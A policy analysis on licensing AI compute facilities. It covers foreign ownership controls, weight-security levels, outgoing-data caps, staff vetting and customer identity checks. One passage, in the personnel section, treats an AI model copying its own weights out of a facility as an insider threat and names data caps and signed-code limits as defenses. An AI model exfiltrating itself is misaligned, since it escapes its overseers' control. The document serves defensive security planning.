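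The Atomic Energy Act forbids the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license a reactor if it has reason to believe that a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or dominates the applicant. One applicant offered to give a committee of American directors sole authority over everything that had to stay under US control.

In its *Order (Granting Summary Disposition of Contention 1)* (2012), the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board reasoned that Congress had listed ownership separately from control, so ownership alone must sometimes be enough to bar a license. If safeguards against control could excuse even 100 percent foreign ownership, the word "owned" would have no effect. The Board didn't consider whether the committee would work. The applicant cited two earlier approvals, but in those, foreign companies had ended up with only 9.9 percent and 2.5 percent of a reactor.

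The company had 60 days to find an American partner and failed. In March 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to review the ruling, but in its *Memorandum and Order* it told its staff to reassess its policy on foreign ownership.

### How the NRC judges control

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no fixed limit on foreign ownership below 100 percent. Early drafts of the Atomic Energy Act barred foreign stakes above 5 percent, but Congress dropped the number. Under the NRC's *Final Standard Review Plan on Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (1999), a foreign party controls an applicant if it has the power to decide matters affecting management or operations, "whether or not exercised." Reviewers look at who can appoint directors and executives, whether any of them also serve foreign companies, and what the applicant owes to foreign lenders. Paying half or more of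 a reactor's cost does not by itself count as foreign control.

One company asked the NRC to set a foreign ownership stake below which it would presume no control. The agency refused because corporate structures vary too much for any such threshold to be safe. This keeps the agency flexible but makes its decisions hard for applicants to predict.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff and judges disagreed about whether Toshiba, a Japanese company, controlled the applicant for a project in South Texas. Toshiba held about 10 percent of the applicant, but the staff concluded that it had control because it was the applicant's only source of financing, had board representation and could appoint the chief financial officer, according to the commission's *South Texas Project Units 3 and 4 Combined License Application* (2013).

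An NRC licensing board overruled the agency's staff in 2014. *Intervenors' Petition for Review of Licensing Board Memorandum and Order LBP-14-03* (Jarmer, 2014) quotes the board's reasoning. The American partner had 90 percent of the votes on most decisions and sole control of those on nuclear safety, security and reliability. The board saw no evidence that the company had sought Toshiba's approval for fear of losing its loans. The board thought it was enough to exclude Toshiba from decisions on those three subjects. Jarmer, a lawyer for the project's opponents, objected that under the NRC's test, power counts even if it is not used.

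His objection would be even stronger for a compute facility. An operator that depends on one lender may put off hiring guards or replacing a faulty monitor even if the lender never tells it to, and voting rules can't prevent that. A license could require the operator to hold enough cash to pay for a year of security without new loans.

### The exemption for allied countries

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lifted the ban on foreign ownership of reactors for governments, companies and citizens of 37 countries: India and 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies. Turkey is a member but didn't qualify, because its defense procurement agency was under US sanctions when the act became law. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026), applicants from the listed countries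 still have to satisfy the commission that licensing them would not endanger national security or public health and safety. The commission (2026) confirmed that the rule would take effect on July 7.

EDF could therefore own all of a new American reactor today if it passed the security review. Investors from other countries, including all the Gulf states, remain under the old rules. Pillsbury (2026) notes that the new rule leaves open how the agency will treat ownership structures that include these investors. That gap would matter more for AI, because Gulf funds are among the industry's largest foreign investors.

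### What foreign owners give up for classified work

The Defense Department uses a graded system for companies that need access to classified information. The more power a foreign investor has over the company, the more of that power the investor must give up.

| Arrangement | Foreign investor's position | What the investor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Owns shares but cannot appoint a director | Access to classified information and any influence over classified contracts |
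| Security control agreement | Has a board seat but not control | The same, with American outside directors overseeing security |
| Special security agreement | Owns or controls the company | Control over security matters and a board majority; it keeps a voice in ordinary business |
| Proxy agreement | Owns or controls the company | Almost all its votes, which American proxy holders cast independently |

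Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner still receives the profits and usually keeps a veto over a few major steps, such as a merger, sale or bankruptcy filing. A special security agreement restricts the owner less, but the company may need extra government approval to see the most sensitive secrets. BAE Systems' American subsidiary, a large defense contractor with a British parent, works under such an agreement.

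These arrangements also regulate visits, electronic communications and shared services between the owner and the company. A compute license would need similar rules. If a foreign parent managed its American subsidiary's computer accounts, for example, its administrators might be able to access the model weights even if the parent had no vote on security decisions.

The NRC has also moved toward matching safeguards to the level of foreign ownership. In 2015 the commissioners told the staff to do this and to write the safeguards into license conditions, according to an industry letter on file with the NRC. A compute agency could apply the four arrangements, almost unchanged, to model weights, customer records and shutdown decisions.

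### The fitness test in banking

Bank regulators check owners and managers whatever their nationality. Britain's "fit and proper" test covers honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. American regulators judge the people who would own and run a new bank on similar grounds. Ordinary employees of a compute facility would also need vetting, but that belongs with its security rules.

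The check happens again when a bank changes hands. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, a buyer must generally give the bank's federal regulator 60 days' notice before acquiring control. Holding 25 percent of any class of voting shares counts as control. At 10 percent, the regulator presumes control if the bank's shares are publicly registered or if nobody else holds more, though the buyer can dispute that presumption. Buyers who act together must count their shares as one holding.

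The notice covers the buyer's business history, finances, criminal convictions and pending lawsuits, the source of the purchase money, and any plans to change the bank's management. The regulator can block the purchase if the buyer's finances might endanger the bank, or if the buyer lacks the necessary competence, experience or integrity. It can also remove a dishonest director later and ban that person from banking.

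The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must consent in writing before anyone takes control of a reactor license, even indirectly by buying the parent company. A compute license needs this protection at least as much, since a site could change owners many times faster than an agency could build a case for closing it.

Mowshowitz feared that scoring applicants on "reputation" could lead to abuse, and a fitness test carries the same risk. The law could reduce that risk by listing the facts that count, such as fraud convictions, export violations, and false statements to regulators.

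### Foreign money in American AI data centers

Foreign capital reaches these sites through shares, loans and purchases of whole companies:

- SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, were among the first four equity investors in OpenAI's Stargate project, announced in January 2025.
- Mubadala Capital, part of an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth group, helped lead a $1.4 billion investment in Crusoe, the builder of the Abilene site, in October 2025.
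- MGX and a group led by BlackRock agreed that same month to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. The seller was Macquarie, an Australian firm.
- MUFG, a Japanese bank, helped arrange $38 billion in loans in late 2025 for sites in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle planned to use.
- Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and MGX joined a $20 billion investment in xAI, the company behind the Colossus sites, in January 2026.

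An investor's influence over these sites depends on its votes, its contracts and its right to appoint people, and companies often keep those terms private. Foreign investment alone doesn't mean that a foreign government controls any of the sites.

### An operator with three outside interests

Suppose a company called Prairie Compute runs a large site in Texas. Its largest shareholder is a Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund, which has 20 percent of the votes and one board seat. A Japanese bank has lent the company $10 billion, secured on its chips. One American AI developer provides 80 percent of the company's revenue.

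The table shows how the existing rules for reactors, classified work and banks would treat each interest if they applied to Prairie Compute.

| Interest | Reactor rules | Classified-work rules | Banking rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf fund | Review of its board seat and any veto rights; no country exemption | Disclosure, because the stake is at least 5 percent; probably a security control agreement | Advance notice and a fitness check, because it holds over 10 percent and nobody holds more |
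| Japanese lender | The debt counts as possible evidence of control, but Japan is exempt if the security review finds no danger | Disclosure of the debt; possible limits on the lender's rights | Nothing while it only lends; notice if it takes a large block of shares after a default |
| American customer | No foreign ownership rule applies | None; a foreign customer supplying 5 percent of revenue would require disclosure | Normally none, because it owns no shares |

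The fund is the easiest of the three to deal with. Its director could vote on budgets and expansion but leave the room when the board discussed model weights, customers or shutdowns. Under a license, the purchase would be examined beforehand. The federal committee that reviews foreign investments might not do this, because a government-backed investor generally has to notify it only when buying at least 25 percent of certain sensitive businesses.

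The lender poses a greater risk if Prairie Compute defaults, because the bank could seize the chips or sell the whole site to a buyer the agency has never examined. The license should bar any new operator from running the machines until it passes the fitness test. To avoid leaving expensive chips idle, the loan contract could name a backup operator that the agency has already approved.

The customer is the hardest case because it could do the most damage to the operator without owning any part of it. If the agency ordered a halt to the developer's training run, Prairie Compute would risk losing most of its income by obeying. Real sites can depend even more on one customer, as Colossus 1 does on Anthropic.

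The Federal Reserve has the closest thing to a rule on control through business dealings. It presumes that a company controls a bank if the company holds at least 15 percent of the bank's votes and their dealings reach 2 percent of the bank's revenue or expenses. A compute license would also have to cover customers that own no shares in the operator. It could require the operator to disclose any customer that supplies more than a third of its revenue, and ban contract terms that penalize the operator for reporting the customer or obeying a halt order.

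The interests could also overlap. MGX, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Stargate. If the Gulf fund also owned part of Prairie Compute's main customer, the agency should judge the shares and the contract together.

### The British proposal to review foreign state ownership

In 2026, Britain's Liberal Democrats proposed a much milder measure, adding new clause 3 to a cybersecurity bill that covers data centers and other essential services. The clause would have required the government to publish a review of the security risks from foreign state ownership or control of the organizations the bill regulates, within six months of the bill becoming law.

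Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three subjects for the review: how many of these organizations foreign states wholly or partly own, whether a state could compel them to allow spying or unauthorized access, and whether ministers' existing powers in the bill are adequate. The clause did not limit foreign ownership or require anyone to sell shares.

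A committee had already rejected an identical clause by nine votes to two in February, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 15* (2026). The minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that checking the ownership of many thousands of organizations in six months would take too many resources, and that publishing the risks would help adversaries. He added that the bill already let ministers issue security directions to a regulated company, whoever was behind the threat (Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026)). When the House of Commons passed the bill on June 16, new clause 3 was not among the three proposals put to a vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

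Narayan's argument about cost is reasonable for rules covering thousands of organizations but weak for a license covering about a hundred sites. Each operator would supply its ownership records with its application, and the agency could keep its assessment secret. Emergency directions are also a poor substitute for knowing the owners, since ministers can't respond to a conflict of interest they haven't noticed.

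### The case against strict limits

The main argument against strict ownership limits is that frontier compute facilities need enormous amounts of capital, so a ban on foreign investors would leave fewer companies able to build them. This could slow construction and strengthen the largest American firms, which can fund construction from their own profits.

Supporters of looser rules cite nuclear power as a warning. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* argues that the NRC treated the law as a near-total ban on majority foreign ownership, and that this held back investment. The Calvert Cliffs case only partly supports this argument. EDF was willing to own the whole project, but the applicant told the judges that a weaker electricity market had made a viable reactor less likely. The applicant might not have built one even with a license.

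Allied investment can also serve American security. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to finance or build data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. If a Gulf fund takes a minority stake in a Texas site instead of building in Abu Dhabi, the machines stay under US jurisdiction.

Country exemptions are risky because a friendly government can change and a company from an allied country can have investors from elsewhere. The ADVANCE Act addresses this risk fairly well by keeping a security review for every applicant. A compute law could do the same, while banning control by governments under a US arms embargo and allowing small, passive stakes. Stakes held by Gulf funds would fall between these two categories and would need the graded safeguards that defense contractors already use.

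## Physical, cyber and personnel security requirements

A fitness test can keep dishonest people from owning a compute facility, but the operator also has to guard against burglars, hackers and its own staff. The level of protection a license should require depends on which attackers the site has to withstand.

### Five security levels

The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways someone might gain access to a model's weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could use each, and defined five security levels. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

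| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access to weights, an insider threat program, tests by elite hackers |
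| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

Like the NRC's design basis threat, the scale first defines an attacker and then the defenses needed against it. Higher levels also require more independent layers of defense (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights.

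SL2 would be too low for a license because its defenses don't address insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It also described its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, so a regulator could not simply copy them into a license.

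### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as building construction and chip design. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but according to the draft, contributors may not endorse all of it.

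The central idea is the "weight enclave," an isolated group of machines in a single building. Only these machines can work directly with the weights of the most sensitive models. They run only code that the company has tested and digitally signed, so a researcher can't log in and experiment. A larger research network surrounds the enclave and has no connection to the internet.

This design would seriously hinder training across several sites. Enclaves in different buildings can't have a direct network connection, and any large transfer between them has to travel on encrypted drives. With current methods, Microsoft could hardly run one training job across Atlanta and Wisconsin that way. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and invite other solutions.

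RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the research ideas behind AI models. Someone can pass on such an idea in a short conversation, so locked rooms and network controls protect ideas less well than they protect model weights. A facility license would do better to focus on weights.

### What Anthropic says it has achieved

In a 2025 talk titled *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force noted that AI companies had not publicly stated which security level they had reached. Anthropic uses its own scale. The standard it adopted in May 2025, which is closest to SL3, is suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers," according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*.

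In its 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights," but does not promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It asks more of the industry. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 safety policy recommends that companies defend against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4.

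In 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain model weights. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary, points out that the company's monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

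By May 2026, Anthropic was also skeptical, based on its early discussions, that SL5's isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. That is a strong reason not to require full SL5 at every licensed site now, although Anthropic is not a neutral judge because it would bear much of the cost.

### Gaps in existing standards

An agency might hope to save time by adopting a standard that data centers already use. The think tank Foundation for American Innovation compared several of them with the needs of a site that one company owns and uses only for training frontier models. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concludes that the most common standards work well for ordinary data centers but that nobody designed them for AI training. It identifies six main gaps:

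- **Internal traffic.** Ordinary defenses inspect data entering and leaving a site. In a training cluster, most data moves between the chips, in volumes too large for the usual inspection tools.
- **Management systems.** Administrators use a separate set of controls to configure and restart the machines. A break-in there could spread across the whole cluster.
- **Hardware suppliers.** A few companies make the specialized equipment, so buyers have little power to demand better security.
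- **Checkpoints.** During a long training run, the developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model. Existing standards don't adequately protect them.
- **Detection and response.** Stopping a cluster to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time.
- **Physical security.** Few standards for commercial data centers deal adequately with the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off.

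The foundation recommends starting with the strictest general controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and adding an overlay that adapts them to AI. The SL5 Task Force took the same approach. By contrast, BIS's AI Diffusion rule relied heavily on FedRAMP High, which RAND treats as one of many SL4 measures.

NIST has begun to fill the gaps. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July, examines threats to the computers, storage and networks in AI data centers. It leaves the perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to later work. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 overlay and a broader framework from Commerce's AI center (NIST, 2026). A licensing law could require the licensing agency to adopt the federal standard once it is finished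 and to use temporary rules until then.

### Physical conditions

The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommends that companies involve security staff before buying or leasing a site, because a bad location can require expensive defenses later. A license application could include the security staff's assessment of neighboring buildings, access roads and local threats.

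The SL5 draft divides buildings inside the fence into "red zones," which must contain any machine that can reach protected information, and "black zones," which have no network path to that information. A red zone has unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, and normally no windows. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following an authorized person in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved locked containers.

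Racks that process the most sensitive models also need shielding that cuts the power of stray radio signals by a factor of 10 billion. Shielding a small room would be manageable, but a large training run spreads a model across much of a site, which can mean thousands of racks. Shielding them all would be a major construction project, so an agency should require it only where it expects an SL5 attacker.

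Custody rules would cover hardware from delivery to destruction. Under the draft, the operator would test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to confirm that their security features work and that they reject unauthorized software. It would also inspect critical components for tampering, for example with X-rays. The rules should extend to cooling and power equipment. The American Security Project warns that much of this equipment comes from a small group of vendors with opaque supply chains, and that US companies have begun buying liquid cooling technology from China.

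A license could require the operator to record the serial number of every chip and drive on arrival, update the record whenever one moves, and keep failed drives in a locked store. Two employees would then watch each failed drive being destroyed on site. Drives need more care than chips at disposal because a discarded drive might still hold a model checkpoint.

### Cyber conditions

Operators can already encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but protecting them while the chips are using them is harder. With a technique called confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step.

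Current chips don't provide everything that SL5 requires. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the computer's main processor for protection, and makers of commercial chips don't claim that their products withstand physical attacks. Designers have to add the missing features years before production. A license could therefore require them only in chips bought after a certain date.

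Encryption would also help divide responsibility at a shared site. At Abilene, for example, OpenAI could hold the keys to its own weights, so that Oracle and Crusoe employees could maintain the machines without being able to read the weights.

The management network needs its own rules, because whoever controls it can control every machine. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating it, tightly restricting access and vetting the companies that supply its low-level software. An inspector could check fairly easily that the network has no route to the internet and that each administrator has a separate account.

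### Limits on outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data protects weights even if other defenses fail. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, a thief can't have stolen more than that over the network. The SL5 draft would enforce the cap in hardware, so an intruder who took over the software could not raise it.

Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, which is 1.6 × 10^13 bits. The time they would take to leave depends on the speed of the connection:

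| Cap on outgoing data | Calculation | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^9 = 16,000 seconds | About 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^8 = 160,000 seconds | About 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^6 = 16 million seconds | About 185 days |

Under the lowest cap, a thief using the whole connection could copy out no more than about a sixth of the weights in 30 days. A monthly comparison of outgoing traffic with approved uses would therefore give the operator several chances to notice the theft before it was complete. The cap has to apply to the site's total traffic, since ten connections of 1 megabit per second each would cut the time needed to copy out all the weights from 185 days to 18.5. The agency should also base the cap on the smallest useful version of the model at the site, because developers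 often make compact copies.

The same cap also limits legitimate users. At about six bytes per English word, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words per second, which is enough for a research team reading a model's answers. But if a million customers each received 20 words per second, the site would need almost 1 gigabit per second, and at that rate an attacker could steal the weights in a few hours. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly, with some thinking companies could limit outgoing data without much inconvenience and others thinking the limits would be harmful and ineffective.

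Text is generally easier to compress than model weights, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, so an operator that compresses outgoing text can lower the cap on outgoing data without cutting off as many answers. If compression reduced the text to a tenth of its size, the site could serve the same million customers at about 100 megabits per second. The operator can also discard a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests letting a message out only if it answers an incoming request, and notes that Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

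A license could set a very low cap for sites that train unreleased models and a higher one for sites that serve the public. The low cap would protect the newest models, which are usually the most valuable to a thief, while the public sites would rely more on monitoring.

### Personnel conditions

A license could make up for the lack of federal rules on background checks. The SL5 draft would give every position one of five sensitivity levels, depending on its access to important models and systems. Everyone would fill in a detailed disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators would also interview applicants and their references. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

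Only employees at the highest level could enter a red zone without an escort, and at least two authorized people would have to be there at all times. A similar two-person rule would apply to sensitive computer commands. For example, two people, including at least one specially vetted custodian, would have to approve copying a set of weights. A thief would then have to recruit or deceive two employees.

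Background checks can miss people whose circumstances change, so employers also have to watch for warning signs after hiring. Under the draft, this oversight would range from periodic criminal record checks for junior positions to close monitoring of how custodians use sensitive systems. People in higher positions would have to report foreign contacts and travel. Because such monitoring is intrusive, a license should limit it to people whose jobs justify it and restrict what the employer does with the information.

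Vetting has to include contractors. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that several people at data-labeling vendors had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but the access had been open for several weeks.

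The SL5 draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of a facility as a kind of insider threat. It leaves specific defenses to a later version, but the data cap and the ban on unapproved code would work against a model as well as a person.

Private companies can probably never vet staff well enough to stop a determined foreign government, because the law limits which records they can see. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their main open questions and suggest that companies may need government help. A licensing law could authorize the agency to arrange government checks for the most sensitive positions.

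### Four ways to enforce the standards

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) studied seven American security programs in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They developed three models for enforcing security at AI companies and a fourth that relies on self-regulation.

| Model | Who it covers | Enforcement | Expected security | Burden on industry |
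|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, government hacking tests, penalties, suspension | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want federal business | Independent audits, loss of authorization | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies that choose to join | Independent audits, loss of certification | Medium to low | Low |
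| Self-regulation with government help | Companies that choose to cooperate | Market pressure only | Low | Low |

A facility license fits the first model, though Congress would have to extend that model from AI developers to the operators of their data centers. Mitch and colleagues think frontier AI may justify strict government rules if it could cause catastrophic harm, and lighter arrangements if the danger is smaller.

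The advantage of industry certification is that engineers who help write a rule are more likely to make it workable and to follow it. An agency could get much of this benefit by consulting engineers when it writes the rules. As in the fourth model, the government could also share intelligence about threats and give companies access to its vetting programs and hacking tests. It could do both and still enforce the rules itself.

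### Fixed rules and performance tests

A fixed rule requires a specific measure, such as installing interlocking doors. A performance test requires a result, such as stopping a hired team from removing a dummy file, and lets the operator decide how to achieve it. RAND warned that a company can follow a flexible framework and remain insecure, while a rigid list can distract it from the weaknesses of its own site.

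The Security Industry Association prefers a flexible approach, with formal risk assessments to guide spending and "proportionate" measures that don't impede operations more than necessary. This is sensible for a company protecting its own property but weaker as a license condition, because much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on the public, and an operator assessing its own risk would have a reason to underestimate it.

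Performance tests are harder to pass with paperwork alone, and RAND's SL4 includes both automated and manual attempts to extract weights. A successful attempt shows that the site has a serious problem. But a team of 20 hackers with a month to work can't imitate 1,000 experts with several years, so a site that passes might still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

It seems best for a license to set fixed rules for features that are hard to change later, such as walls, entrances and hardware data caps, and to require regular tests of monitoring, staff behavior and response times. Mitch and colleagues propose a similar mix for their government-enforced model.

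For the same reason, a license could require SL3 when a site opens, set a date for SL4, and require new sites to include the parts of SL5 that are hard to add afterwards. A site that started construction in December 2026 and took as long to build as Abilene would open in the spring of 2029, about when the SL5 Task Force hopes its highest level will be achievable.

### Who pays

Operators would normally pay for these measures and pass on what they could to their customers. The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps in cyber and physical defenses at American AI sites will cost at least $2 billion beyond current projections by 2030. That is 0.4 percent of the $500 billion in computing capacity that the group wants companies to add. Full SL5 could cost far more, and slower research might cost more than guards or shielding. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would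 reduce productivity and collaboration.

There is a case for public funding of the highest security level. Companies can't reasonably match a foreign government's resources by themselves, and the whole country benefits if they keep dangerous models out of that government's hands. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach that level. The government could pay for research and staff vetting while operators paid for their own buildings and guards, since many are wealthy companies that profit from the models.

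Smaller operators object because many security costs don't shrink with the site. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time employees, and a two-person rule doubles that to 8.4. A 25-megawatt site needs the same 8.4 people as a 1,000-megawatt site, so it pays 40 times as much per megawatt for that post. Strict rules could therefore push customers toward the largest companies. Mitch and colleagues warn about such barriers and recommend matching requirements to each company's risk and capacity.

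A size threshold would exempt most small companies. Anthropic (2026), for example, proposes legislation with a threshold of more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. But the size of a company or site is a poor guide to how well it should protect model weights, because a thief needs only one copy and would probably look for the least protected one. Any site that holds a frontier model's weights should meet the same security standard. A small operator that can't afford to meet it could still host less dangerous models.

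## Customer checks: California's vetoed SB 1047 and the federal rules

Good security does not stop a dangerous customer from renting a compute facility's machines. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill mostly about AI developers, who were also the focus of most of the argument over it. One section would have required companies that run computing clusters to find out who was renting their machines and why.

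### What SB 1047 asked of operators

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a computing cluster as machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and usable for training AI. S.5616 later used the same computing threshold. SB 1047's duties would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model," one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at cloud prices.

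The operator needed written procedures to:

- obtain the customer's "basic identifying information and business purpose," including how it paid
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat both steps before each use by a returning customer
- store the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times
- keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
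- be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the customer's resources

The list of identifying information matches, nearly word for word, the one in a 2021 executive order on foreign hackers who rent American servers. It includes credit card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets, which help to catch a hacker renting a few servers but reveal little about a company signing a $100 million contract. The section did not require information about who owned the customer, so a shell company with a working phone number could have passed the check.

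SB 1047 would also have let operators accept customers that looked suspicious without reporting them to anyone. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been $50,000, or 0.05 percent of a $100 million rental.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it should have accounted for whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for important decisions. These objections concerned the rules for developers, and he did not criticize the customer checks in his veto message. However, SB 53, which he signed a year later, left them out.

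### The federal proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department had proposed its own checks in January 2024, under the same 2021 order. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Unlike SB 1047, the proposal covered beneficial owners, meaning anyone who ultimately owned at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it.

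Cloud companies would also have had to tell Commerce, generally within 15 days, when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. That requirement was based on the 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. The identity checks had a separate legal basis, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule for either requirement.

The federal proposal would have been a poor fit for a facility license because it covered foreign students renting a single server but not an American company training the largest model in the world. A license should instead exempt small jobs and cover large ones, whatever the customer's nationality.

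### The rule on Chinese companies' remote use

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A rule in force since November 19, 2026, closes much of this gap. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

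The rule regulates the export of chips, not the rental of computing. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't escape the requirement by not asking who the data center's customers are. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, and it decides license applications case by case.

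The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance," according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

- One H100: 1,980 × 8 = about 15,800 units
- Threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

That is only four or five of the racks at Microsoft's Fairwater site. At their theoretical maximum speed, 760 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model quickly. The rule also counts linked data centers together, unlike S.5616.

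The rule applies to chips an operator already has. If an overseas data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a license even if the original export was legal. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

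The license requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. This exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model. An operator would have to compare the customer's stated purpose with its actual usage.

The gap is larger inside the United States, where this rule, like other export rules, does not seem to cover a Chinese company renting the same chips in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act could help by giving BIS direct authority over remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, as Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it.

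| | SB 1047 | 2024 federal proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Operators of very large clusters | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters and overseas data centers |
| Which customers | Those using enough computing to train a covered model | All foreign customers | Companies based in, or with a parent in, Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| Ownership check | None | Owners of 25 percent or more, and anyone with substantial control | Direct and indirect ownership or control |
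| Result | Records for the attorney general on request | Reports on some foreign training runs | License needed above about 760 H100s |
| Status | Vetoed | Apparently never finished | In force |

### One check, step by step

A license condition could combine the best parts of all three. Suppose Larkspur, a company registered in Ireland, asks Prairie Compute, the imaginary Texas operator, for 40,000 H100s for 90 days. The check might go as follows.

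1. Prairie Compute looks Larkspur up in the Irish company register and calls a number it has found independently. It confirms that the person signing the contract works there and has authority to sign.
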